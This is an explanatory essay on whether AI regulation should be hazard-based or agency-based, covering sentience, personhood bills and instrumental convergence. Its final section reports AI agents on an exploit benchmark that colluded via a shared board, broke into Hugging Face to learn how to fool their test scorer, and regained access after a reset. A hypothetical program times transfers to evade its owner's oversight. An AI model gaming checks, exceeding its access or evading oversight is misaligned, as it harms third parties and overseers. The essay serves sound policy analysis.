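# Regulating AI like explosives or radioactive material: hazard-based and agency-based framings of AI risk

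## What the two framings say

Laws on explosives, radioactive sources and dangerous chemicals classify materials by the harm they can do. An inspector who finds dynamite in an unlicensed shed can act without knowing how it works inside. Supporters of the hazard-based framing want lawmakers to regulate AI the same way, by working out how much damage a system can do and setting duties to match for whoever builds, holds or uses it. The agency-based framing starts from the fact that an AI system, unlike dynamite, may pursue goals. On this view, the pursuit of goals is the decisive danger, so rules should target systems that do it. Outside specialist circles, the worry about goals often turns into a question about whether the system is sentient or about to become so.

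Many people hold parts of both views. The disagreement matters most when someone has to define which systems a law covers, and by late 2026 several competing AI safety proposals were before the United States Congress.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is something with the capacity to cause harm, whether or not anyone comes near it. Exposure is the contact between a hazard and the people or things it could harm, including how many are exposed, how much and how often. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from the hazard, given that exposure. A drum of poison in a sealed vault is a large hazard but a small risk. Moving it to a school kitchen greatly increases the risk without changing the hazard.

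A famous confusion over these words arose in October 2015, when the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) put processed meat in Group 1, its category for things that cause cancer in humans. Tobacco smoking is also in Group 1, and newspapers understandably equated the two. Quality Assurance Magazine, a food-industry title, quoted the line "Meat is the new tobacco" from the Huffington Post.

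That conclusion was wrong because IARC grades how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Group 1, the top group, normally requires convincing studies of exposed people. IARC put red meat one step lower, in Group 2A, because the human studies were less conclusive. So a weak but well-established cause of cancer goes into Group 1, while a possibly stronger one that nobody has studied properly goes into a lower group.

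The risks differ greatly in size. Kurt Straif of IARC told Euronews (2015) that risk rises by about 18 percent for every 50 grams of processed meat a person eats daily, a weaker effect than tobacco's. The increase is relative, so if 50 people in 1,000 would have developed the cancer anyway (an illustrative figure), 59 would develop it if they all ate 50 grams a day. Exposure varies just as widely within Group 1. Nearly everyone breathes polluted air, but few people are ever exposed to 1,2-dichloropropane, a chemical that causes a rare bile duct cancer. The agencies are still explaining the difference between hazard and risk, IARC in an infographic (2024) and WHO in *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026).

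The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If testers show beyond doubt that a model can write working malicious code, they have strong evidence of a hazard, but they have not yet found out how much damage the code could do, how many people can access the model, or how well potential targets are defended.

Comparisons with nuclear weapons need the same care, because the speaker may mean that the evidence of danger is strong, that the worst outcome is terrible, or that the terrible outcome is likely. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the engineer Masoud Makrehchi (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its worst-case consequences, not its physics, because failures in both may be catastrophic and irreversible. He expects the typical effects of AI to be governable with ordinary tools such as audits, standards and liability.

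### Two meanings of "hazard-based"

The phrase "hazard-based" was used in chemicals law before it was used in the AI debate. It describes a rule based on a substance's inherent properties rather than on expected exposure. A hazard-based regulator might ban a dye because it can cause cancer, without estimating how much of it reaches anyone's skin. A risk-based regulator would make that estimate first, and might allow the dye inside sealed machinery.

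People have long disagreed about this. After the meat announcement, the Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade body for American food companies, urged IARC to take a risk-based approach so that consumers would get less confusing information. One of the association's own analysts reported this in Quality Assurance Magazine, and its members had products to sell, but given the headlines, the complaint had some merit. IARC identifies hazards and leaves regulation to governments. It flags hazards even where present risks are very low, because new uses or unforeseen exposures could push the risks far above today's level. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI, since a developer who releases a general-purpose model cannot list everything that people will connect it to.

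In the AI debate, "hazard-based" mainly means judging a system by how dangerous it is, regardless of whether it thinks, wants or feels. A regulator who is hazard-based in this sense can still give great weight to exposure, for example by imposing light duties on a model that runs on one isolated computer and heavy duties on the same model once millions of people can use it. A chemicals lawyer would call that regulator risk-based. From here on, "hazard-based" has the AI meaning unless the text specifies the chemicals-law meaning.

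### Agency, sentience and an empty bank account

Agency means choosing actions because they lead to an outcome, and adjusting them when obstacles appear. Something can have agency without having feelings. A chess program, for example, has a narrow kind of agency because it selects moves that lead towards a win and switches plans when its opponent blocks one. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. It does not need much agency, since a newborn baby can feel pain long before it can plan anything.

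A hypothetical case shows why the definitions matter. A customer gives a household-finance program access to her bank account, which holds $9,000, and the next morning the account is empty. A programmer's mistake may have turned a $900 rent payment into a $9,000 one. A thief may have gotten her password and told the program to send him everything. Or the program may have emptied the account without any bug or thief. She had asked it to earn as much interest as possible, so it tried to move her savings to a high-interest foreign account that locks deposits away for five years. When her bank's limit on single transfers blocked the payment, the program split the sum into smaller transfers.

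A law with a harm trigger would cover all three cases, because she cannot get at her $9,000 in any of them. It could also apply in advance, as explosives law does, by requiring safeguards before the sale of any program that can empty an account, whatever might cause it to do so. The weakness of this approach lies in the choice of safeguard. A limit on single transfers would have stopped the mistaken rent payment, but it did not stop the program that was trying to earn interest, because that program found a way around it.

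With a goal trigger, investigators would have to establish whether the program chose the transfers to achieve an outcome. The interest case clearly qualifies. The rent mistake does not, although the customer lost just as much money. The theft is harder to classify because the goal was the thief's and the program may only have carried out one instruction. The chess program cannot hurt anybody but meets the definition of agency, so lawmakers who want a goal trigger would have to add a condition about harm to exclude it.

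If the law applied only to sentient programs, the investigators would have to find out whether the program feels anything, and the bank's records could not help them. If they decided that it feels nothing, the law would not apply to any version of the story and so would not help the customer.

Serious writing on AI regulation sometimes raises questions about feelings when discussing accountability rather than danger. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), an Irish Times column on AI and disarmament, asks of AI "Does it suffer?" while considering whether an AI system could be held to account, in the way that a criminal chief executive can go to prison. The columnist answers no. When the column defends comparing AI with nuclear weapons, it argues from the harm AI might do, such as attacks on the computer systems that everything else depends on.

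### Where the framings come from

The hazard-based framing has no single author. It borrows from laws on dangerous things, which often developed quickly and after somebody got hurt. A newsletter essay, Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), recounts some of this history. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. By 1870 the French government required a licence to make explosives, and negotiations for one were still unfinished when war with Prussia broke out, so the Prussians had dynamite and the French did not. In 1913 a flask of mustard gas broke in a Berlin laboratory and put a chemist in hospital for two months. Armies used the gas in 1917, and an international agreement outlawed chemical weapons in 1925, twelve years after the accident.

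The essay then applies the lesson to AI. A system might kill people because someone ordered it to or because it treats them as raw material, and the essay compares both cases to a gas leak: "It doesn't matter why the gas is released." The reason surely doesn't matter to the people breathing the gas, but it may matter to an engineer trying to prevent another release, because an AI system, unlike gas, might look for gaps in its containment.

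Another strand comes from tort law, which lets people who suffer harm claim compensation. It has long had a category for activities that stay dangerous even when the people running them are careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in that category. He was writing in the month when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he thinks the loud arguments about existential risk had left unanswered the more basic question of who should pay.

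An early version of the agency-based framing appears in a lecture that Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave in December 1959 and the journal *Science* printed the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes a belief that Wiener attributes to the general public, that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in, so people can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a type of program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer, using tactics that could be quite unforeseen. Machines also work faster than people, so a machine may finish a task before anyone understands what it is doing.

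Norbert Wiener illustrates the danger with a bottle factory whose owner sets the machinery to maximise production. The machinery works as instructed, but the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. People still cite the paper for its warning that if we use a machine that we cannot interrupt, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

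The disaster in Wiener's warning happens only if the machine has the wrong purpose and people have no chance to intervene. An owner who checked his warehouse every Friday would lose only a week's bottles. The argument does not depend on the machine's feelings, and the machine's purpose comes from people. Wiener comes nearer to the modern fear in a passage on slavery, where he observes that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both clever and obedient, and that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This is weak evidence about machines, because slaves had interests of their own before anyone gave them an order.

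Wiener also gave a reason not to group computers with explosives. He wrote that the machines of the Victorian era were far less hazardous than those of 1960 because they "involved only power", without any degree of thinking or communication. He considered machines hazardous, but did not think the hazard came only from their power.

### Who argues for each, and what turns on it

The hazard-based case is popular with people who want rules soon and can point to existing ones. Robert Reich (2026), a former US labor secretary, notes that we don't let corporations come up with new nuclear weapons or pathogens, and asks why AI should be different. The comparison works as a slogan, but it doesn't define which AI systems are dangerous enough to count, which is the hard part. In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a government scale of AI hazard levels to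 fill this gap. The scale would cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning a system that acts against its operators' intent and that they cannot readily stop.

On the agency side, the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to keep the most capable systems from being built. His *How to not build AGI* (2025) proposes a way to prevent artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In the subtitle of a later essay, he warns that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Dynamite, by contrast, adds to the power of whoever holds it. If Aguirre is right about superintelligent agents, their holders are also in danger, and a law that only vets holders misses part of the risk.

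In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson describes the same fear but argues against the regulation it inspires. He writes that we usually use legal liability to deal with things that escape and hurt people. People call for strict global controls on AI because they fear that AI systems could become so powerful, and coordinate so well, that liability no longer restrains them. Hanson objects that no natural line separates AI from other software, so a regulator with a mandate over "powerful AI" might end up in charge of most computing. This is a problem for the hazard-based framing too, because there is no test for dangerous software comparable to a chemist's test for nitroglycerin.

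Two proposals before Congress show how much a law's reach depends on what triggers it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. These include the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models have both abilities. If they are right, their bill would make it illegal to develop or even possess systems that companies are already selling. The magazine is hostile to the bill, but the inference is sound. Although fear of superintelligence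 motivated the bill, at least these two criteria concern what a system can do and don't mention what it pursues.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with a much narrower trigger. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft therefore bases its threshold on the size of the harm and includes the agency-based concern, a model's escape, as one of three qualifying causes. In the terms of chemicals law, the draft is risk-based, because officials would have to show that the harm is foreseeable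 and near.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not block a model that had escaped its developer's control if, as far as anyone could tell, it was not about to hurt anybody. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the same model would be illegal if it had even one listed trait, and would have been illegal before it escaped.

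## Whether sentience should count

The argument for leaving sentience out of AI safety law is that harm follows from what a system can do, and a system can be very capable without experiencing anything. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in a footnote to his 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Russell's *Written Testimony* describes the original aim of AI research as machines that match or exceed people in every relevant dimension, and the footnote leaves sentience out of those dimensions. Russell writes that "competence is the problem", contrary to the impression given by films such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* that the trouble starts when a machine unexpectedly becomes conscious. Competence is also the problem for a person losing at chess to a better program, who would lose even if the program had no desire to win.

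The physicist Max Tegmark uses a heat-seeking missile to argue that a machine can be dangerous without being sentient. Someone being chased by one has good reason to be frightened, even though it has no experiences. But the missile steers towards heat and corrects its course when the target turns, which is a narrow kind of agency and makes it more dangerous than an unguided rocket with the same warhead. The example therefore shows that the danger doesn't depend on feelings, but leaves open whether it depends on goals.

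Russell has also offered a thought experiment, which the cognitive scientist Rufin VanRullen quotes in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025). In it, you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. Someone then tells you that the program will be conscious while it runs. Russell argues that your prediction should not change at all, and VanRullen agrees.

This argument is convincing, but it assumes that you have worked out what the program will do. Nobody can do that for a large language model, and Russell himself told the senators that the internal workings of such models are largely impossible to understand. When people cannot predict behaviour from the code, they have to look for clues, and sentience might be one. How useful it is depends on whether it goes along with dangerous behaviour and whether anyone can detect it.

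### "It is not sentient, so it is safe"

A lack of sentience does not make things safe as a general rule, since dynamite is not sentient and is still dangerous. People who find the inference persuasive about software are probably also assuming something about control. VanRullen describes the intuition that conscious beings seem free and beyond our control, while machines do not. On this reasoning, a machine without feelings has no will of its own, so it does only what people tell it to do and is therefore safe.

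Both parts of that reasoning are wrong. A machine without feelings can do things it was not told to do, as Wiener's checkers programs did when they beat their programmers with unforeseen tactics. A machine that does exactly what it is told can also be very dangerous, most obviously when a thief gives the orders.

Software can cause harm by pursuing the goal it was given, even when nobody intends harm. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) is named after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew because it follows the logic of its mission. The essay's real examples include trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash while optimising for speed and profit, and a YouTube recommender that promoted controversy because it kept people watching. The essay overstates its case when it describes such systems as eliminating obstacles, "including humans", since a stock market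 crash does not fit that description. But both systems caused real harm, and that harm did not depend on the software having feelings. Brookings warns that if lawmakers wait for AI to become conscious before they take a danger seriously, they will be late in dealing with harms that are already happening.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that existential risk need not depend on consciousness, hostility or any intention to hurt people, though it adds that advanced AI does not imply extinction. It distinguishes a system's abilities, its influence over real operations and the failure of preventive controls from the final catastrophe. A regulator could investigate all of these without examining what the system feels.

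The opposite inference, that a system is dangerous because it is sentient, is no better. VanRullen imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. He thinks the result would be about as clever as a cockroach or a mouse. That estimate was low even before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The wand would not change whether the system could break into computers.

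### How sentience could affect the risk

The wand changes one thing at a time, and real engineering may not allow that. Under a hypothesis that VanRullen calls "conscious supremacy", some advanced abilities, perhaps including general reasoning, are out of reach for anything that is not conscious. Companies competing to build more capable systems would then end up building conscious ones, possibly without meaning to, and the most dangerous systems would all be conscious. (Consciousness here means having any experience at all, which is broader than sentience, since an experience might feel neither good nor bad.)

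The evidence for such a link comes from animals and is shaky. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) holds that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle but correlated in fact. It also concedes that this reasoning may be circular, because we decide which animals are conscious partly by how intelligent they are.

Even a solid correlation between sentience and certain abilities would be of little use to a regulator, because testers can look for the abilities directly and have no comparable test for sentience. One approach applies many theories of consciousness to a system and combines the results into a single probability. According to Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, the latest modelling gave probabilities from 1 percent to 80 percent, depending on the assumptions.

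Consciousness might also make AI safer. Empathy seems to require consciousness, so a system that knew what pain was like might be more reluctant to cause it. VanRullen identifies at least two companies that list promoting artificial consciousness among their aims, as a way to reduce existential risk. He regards this benefit as only conceivable, and notes that the main existential threats so far, such as nuclear proliferation, have come from human beings, who are conscious. He adds that people might fail to recognise that a powerful system is conscious and mistreat it, giving an otherwise harmless system a reason to turn on them.

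Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, makes the most recent case that whether an AI is sentient matters to safety. His argument mostly concerns what an AI system believes about itself. He argues that a system with good reason to believe it is not conscious would have no selfish moral ground for resisting shutdown and could not regard itself as an end in itself. Hoel worries most about the "utility monster", a being that gets so much more well-being out of resources than anyone else that it would receive everything under a moral theory that adds up well-being. An AI that thought it was such a being might conclude that killing all humans was morally correct. In Hoel's view, this would be a case of successfully giving an AI moral values rather than of an AI going rogue.

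His remedy is to build "qualiaphobic" systems, designed so that theories of consciousness apply to them as little as possible. The extreme example is a lookup table, which only matches each input to a stored output.

Hoel's argument makes the strong assumption that a system's moral reasoning controls what it does. It also depends more on whether the system believes it is sentient than on whether it is. A system that felt nothing but believed it was conscious would have the same excuse for resisting shutdown, and a sentient system convinced that it felt nothing would have none. Hoel wants the belief to be justified, presumably because a clever system might recognise as unfounded a belief that developers had simply trained into it. But a safety inspector could test directly whether the system accepts being switched off.

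Hoel accepts that a non-conscious system might still resist shutdown for unselfish reasons, deceive people without being detected, or learn to game the measure that its training rewards. People could also use it in extremely dangerous ways.

Users' mistaken beliefs about sentience are a more immediate problem. VanRullen points out that people who think a chatbot is conscious might hurt themselves or others for the sake of its supposed interests. A chatbot only has to seem sentient for this to happen, so a regulator who wanted to prevent such harm would look at how the product presents itself.

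### Danger and moral status

Sentience matters much more to how people may treat an AI system. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) states the common view that if a system can suffer, people can wrong it. The system would then have moral status, meaning its interests would count for their own sake, but this would not make it any more or less dangerous. The law already separates these matters for wild animals. They are sentient, but liability rules classify them by how dangerous they are.

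The two questions do meet in practice, because some safety measures might hurt a system that could feel them. Hoel's examples include resetting a model's memories, retiring it, and putting it through simulated attacks. If models were sentient, developers would have a moral reason to find gentler methods, but the public would need just as much protection as before. (Some writers would give AI systems legal rights in order to make people safer, which is a separate argument and does not need the systems to feel anything.)

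MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) warns that people might torture a conscious AI if they fail to recognize that it is conscious, or sacrifice human safety for nothing if they see consciousness where there is none. VanRullen adds that the remedies for these two mistakes conflict, since one involves persuading users that their AI only seems conscious and the other persuading them that it deserves moral consideration.

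*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) suggests making the problem more tractable by asking whether a system's states are good or bad for it (their valence) instead of whether it is conscious. This may well be a better way to look for suffering, but it would not help anyone estimate how much damage a system could do.

### State laws on AI sentience and personhood

Several American states have tried to settle part of this by statute, starting with Idaho in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, reports that Representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robot sex workers. The resulting law, which Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status* (2026) reproduces, denies personhood to AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. It does not mention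 sentience or make anyone responsible for harm. It preserves the legal personhood of corporations, which have no feelings, and denies personhood to dogs, which do, so legal personhood has little to do with the capacity to feel.

Utah followed with the Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The chapter defines personhood to include legal obligations as well as rights (Utah Legislature, 2024). An AI system in Utah therefore cannot owe anybody compensation, but the section does not specify who owes it instead. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the law in court as vague and unconstitutional. The section was still in the 2026 code published by Counsel Stack.

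The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go much further by declaring AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state" and barring them from marrying, owning property or running companies. It would make "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the system causes. Developers and manufacturers could also be liable if a defect caused the harm. Owners would have to supervise any system that could affect public safety and use risk controls "commensurate with the AI's level of potential harm". Either owners or developers would have to report serious incidents. Representative Thad Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025. It was still in a House committee in August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's listing, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

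Missouri came closer to passing a similar bill. State Senator Joe Nicola told the Missouri Independent that he wanted to make sure nobody could "blame the machine" (*Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds*, 2026). The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* has the same declaration of non-sentience as Ohio's bill and divides responsibility similarly among owners, users and developers. It adds that nobody may escape liability by attributing the harm solely to an AI system's "autonomous or emergent behavior".

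The full Senate passed a later version on 6 May 2026. Six days later, the House Emerging Issues Committee voted against it, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. The Columbia Missourian reported that the vote was unanimous. But the same committee voted 10 to 0 for a House version that declared AI nonsentient, as the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* records. That version made the deployer or user responsible and spared companies punitive damages for negligence if they followed set standards. It did not become law either. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) lists a ban on advertising AI as a therapist as the only AI provision the legislature passed that year.

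Opponents of the Senate bill focused on money. Rural senators feared losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband funds if Missouri defied the Trump administration on AI regulation. *Opposition Testimony* (2026), from the technology trade association NetChoice, objected to the liability rules and to treating AI systems as products, but not to the non-sentience clause. The bill also included rules on chatbots and campaign advertisements, so its defeat cannot be attributed to the liability rules alone.

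If legislators removed the declaration of non-sentience from the Ohio or Missouri bill, the same people would still have to supervise dangerous systems, report accidents and pay for harm. A separate clause in each bill prevents an AI system from bearing liability. So despite their titles, the bills are hazard-based in effect. Their duties depend on what a system might do to people, not on whether it has feelings. The Idaho and Utah provisions deny AI a legal status but do not regulate its dangers.

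The declaration would still matter to moral status. A legislature cannot determine by vote whether an AI system feels anything, yet the declaration would commit the state to one answer whatever researchers later found. *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that people can no longer dismiss the possibility that leading AI systems are conscious. It cites an experiment in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, discussed consciousness in every conversation. This is weak evidence, since training encourages language models to talk about themselves as people do.

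For public safety, the bills' rules on responsibility matter far more than sentience. Under Ohio's bill, for example, the bank customer whose program locked up her $9,000 is a user who "employed the AI", so she might be responsible for her own loss unless she could prove a defect. She could reply that the bill defines an owner to include any company that creates or controls an AI system, which would make the program's developer an owner too. The bill does not make clear which of them should pay.

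## Whether goals make a system more dangerous

The agency-based argument holds that a system that pursues a goal can endanger people even if the goal is harmless and nobody wants anyone hurt. This goes beyond the case of a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its own course toward a target that a person chose. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it more precise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

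### From a harmless goal to harmful behaviour

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. His example is a robot that plays chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so by its own measure letting that happen is a very bad move. It could play better with more computing power, which gives it a reason to break into other machines. Unless its designers are very careful, he says, the robot will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

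Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, so he argues that we can't count on a machine clever enough to do harm also being wise enough not to. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it doesn't mean that giving a system a chosen goal would be easy.

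Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence links strange goals to dangerous behaviour. Some intermediate objectives improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. Even a system that puts no value on its own survival has a reason to stay in existence until its work is finished. Anyone who might switch it off or change its goal is then an obstacle, and anyone who owns something useful is a possible source of resources.

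Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", and Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, and we wouldn't say they have a drive to file them.

Suppose the household-finance program that locked up a customer's $9,000 has a plan for moving her savings that works 90 percent of the time if nobody stops it. If it makes the transfers in the afternoon, there is a 30 percent chance that she notices and cancels them, so the plan succeeds 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent of the time. If it makes them at 3 a.m., the chance that she cancels falls to 10 percent and the plan succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. A program that ranks plans by their chance of success will choose 3 a.m. It doesn't have to dislike her or fear cancellation to make this choice, because the chance that she cancels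 lowers a plan's ranking.

The program would even choose a worse plan to avoid her. If the night-time route worked only 75 percent of the time when left alone, it would still succeed 67.5 percent of the time overall, compared with 63 percent for the other plan. The two plans would tie if the night-time route worked 70 percent of the time when left alone.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, writes that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this kind of reasoning, while adults at his lectures stood up red in the face to object. The reasoning is indeed easy to follow. People can still reasonably doubt whether real systems meet its assumptions, and there are several:

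- The program compares whole plans by how likely they are to succeed. A program that only copied the habits of human bookkeepers would not.
- It has a fair estimate of the chance that someone will stop it.
- It has some option that changes that chance.
- A cancelled plan counts as a failure, and nothing else in the ranking makes up for it, such as a penalty for acting behind the customer's back.

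Designers can try to remove the last assumption by giving the program credit when the customer cancels. If a cancelled plan earned 90 percent of the credit for a successful one, both plans would score exactly 90 percent and the program would have no reason to avoid her. But if a cancelled plan earned full credit, the afternoon plan would score 93 percent and the night-time plan 91, so the program would have a reason to get itself cancelled. Designers therefore have to set the credit correctly, but in a real system nobody knows the 90 percent figure in advance. Omohundro's claim still leaves room for them to succeed, because he defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

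The two men also disagree about how consistently an advanced system would rank its plans. Omohundro expects systems to be pushed towards consistency because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for each trip without ending up better off. He argues that a system that can rewrite itself would remove such flaws before anyone exploited them. Bostrom replies in effect that this depends on who is around to exploit them, since an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little from a few incoherent beliefs, and correcting them takes effort.

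Bostrom also qualifies his claim about resources. An agent with technology that made gathering them very easy might never stop, even if its only goal were to make 32 paperclips, since it could always use more resources to check its count. For an agent that lacks such technology or has strong competitors, gathering more may not be worthwhile. Today's systems are in the second position, so his picture of a machine colonising the universe gives little guidance about them. His more modest claim, that a system may work around whatever blocks its task, applies to them much more directly.

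### What goals add to a hazard

An engineer can list the ways a container of nitroglycerin might fail, such as by cracking, and make each of them unlikely. The nitroglycerin will not search for remaining weaknesses or adapt to the improvements. Omohundro warned that an intelligent system will treat any barriers as "problems to solve", and he doubted that designers could keep up with the ways around them.

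Repetition makes this worse. Take a barrier that fails on one attempt in 1,000. A single attempt will almost certainly not get through. If 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds. If the successful agent can tell the others how it got through, the barrier has then failed for all of them. (Real attempts are not independent, since copies of one model may all make the same mistake, but agents that share their failures can also improve on them.)

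Pathogens are an intermediate case. They multiply, spread and evolve resistance, and the law already treats them differently from chemicals. But a virus cannot read about safety measures and plan around them. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI read the research paper describing their test and used it to plan how to cheat.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face knew at first that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its computers, but not whose model the system used. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then said its own models were responsible.

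*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents were doing. The three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models.

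OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a specified weakness in software. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Many of them had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included weaknesses that cannot be exploited. The developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets have this problem.

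Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in shared software and set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 of them were using it. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They assigned each other parts of the work and created rules for vetoing risky actions. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

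Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into another company's systems mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts of the motive were slightly wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no malicious intent and that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but the agents already had a way to produce the right answers. They believed, from reading the research paper, that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers by the permitted method. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

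The agents also knew that they were outside the limits of their task. Some raised ethical doubts, and one refused to take part, but doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what others were doing, but none did.

### Pursuit of a goal, or a badly guarded tool

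This incident can be described almost entirely as poor safety management. OpenAI gave hacking tasks to a huge number of agents, let some of them run for days, and connected them through software that did not keep their activity separate. It had also turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, because they would have interfered with the test. The investigators thought the filters would probably have stopped many of the actions in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. By OpenAI's own account, agents first communicated unexpectedly in May and caused an outage in early July. A chemical plant with a similar record would be in serious trouble, and an inspector could fault OpenAI on the same grounds without a theory of what the agents wanted.

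The events of early July are harder to explain that way, because the contents of a tank don't look for another way out after a leak is repaired. After the outage, OpenAI paused some evaluations and worked to fix the vulnerability behind it. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the shared software, which erased the agents' earlier messages. New test runs began the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were communicating through the software again, and by 13 July they had regained administrator access to it.

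The agents' stated reasons also fit the instrumental argument fairly well. The investigators used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as interested more broadly in gaining shared infrastructure or login details. The second motive looks like small-scale resource acquisition. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them but hoped that more access would be useful. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

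Self-preservation is a different matter, because some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. One went ahead after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". This is the opposite of what a crude version of the theory predicts, in which every agent clings to its own existence. It fits better with Bostrom's version. He wrote that software agents can easily make exact copies of themselves, so preserving one particular copy may matter little to them. Many of the volunteers also believed that the scorer would already disqualify them, so they thought they had little to lose. Other agents did protect their chances. One called off an experiment after estimating that it would help the agent in fewer than 5 percent of cases and ruin its task in perhaps 20 percent or more. The finance program makes the same kind of comparison when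 it chooses 3 a.m.

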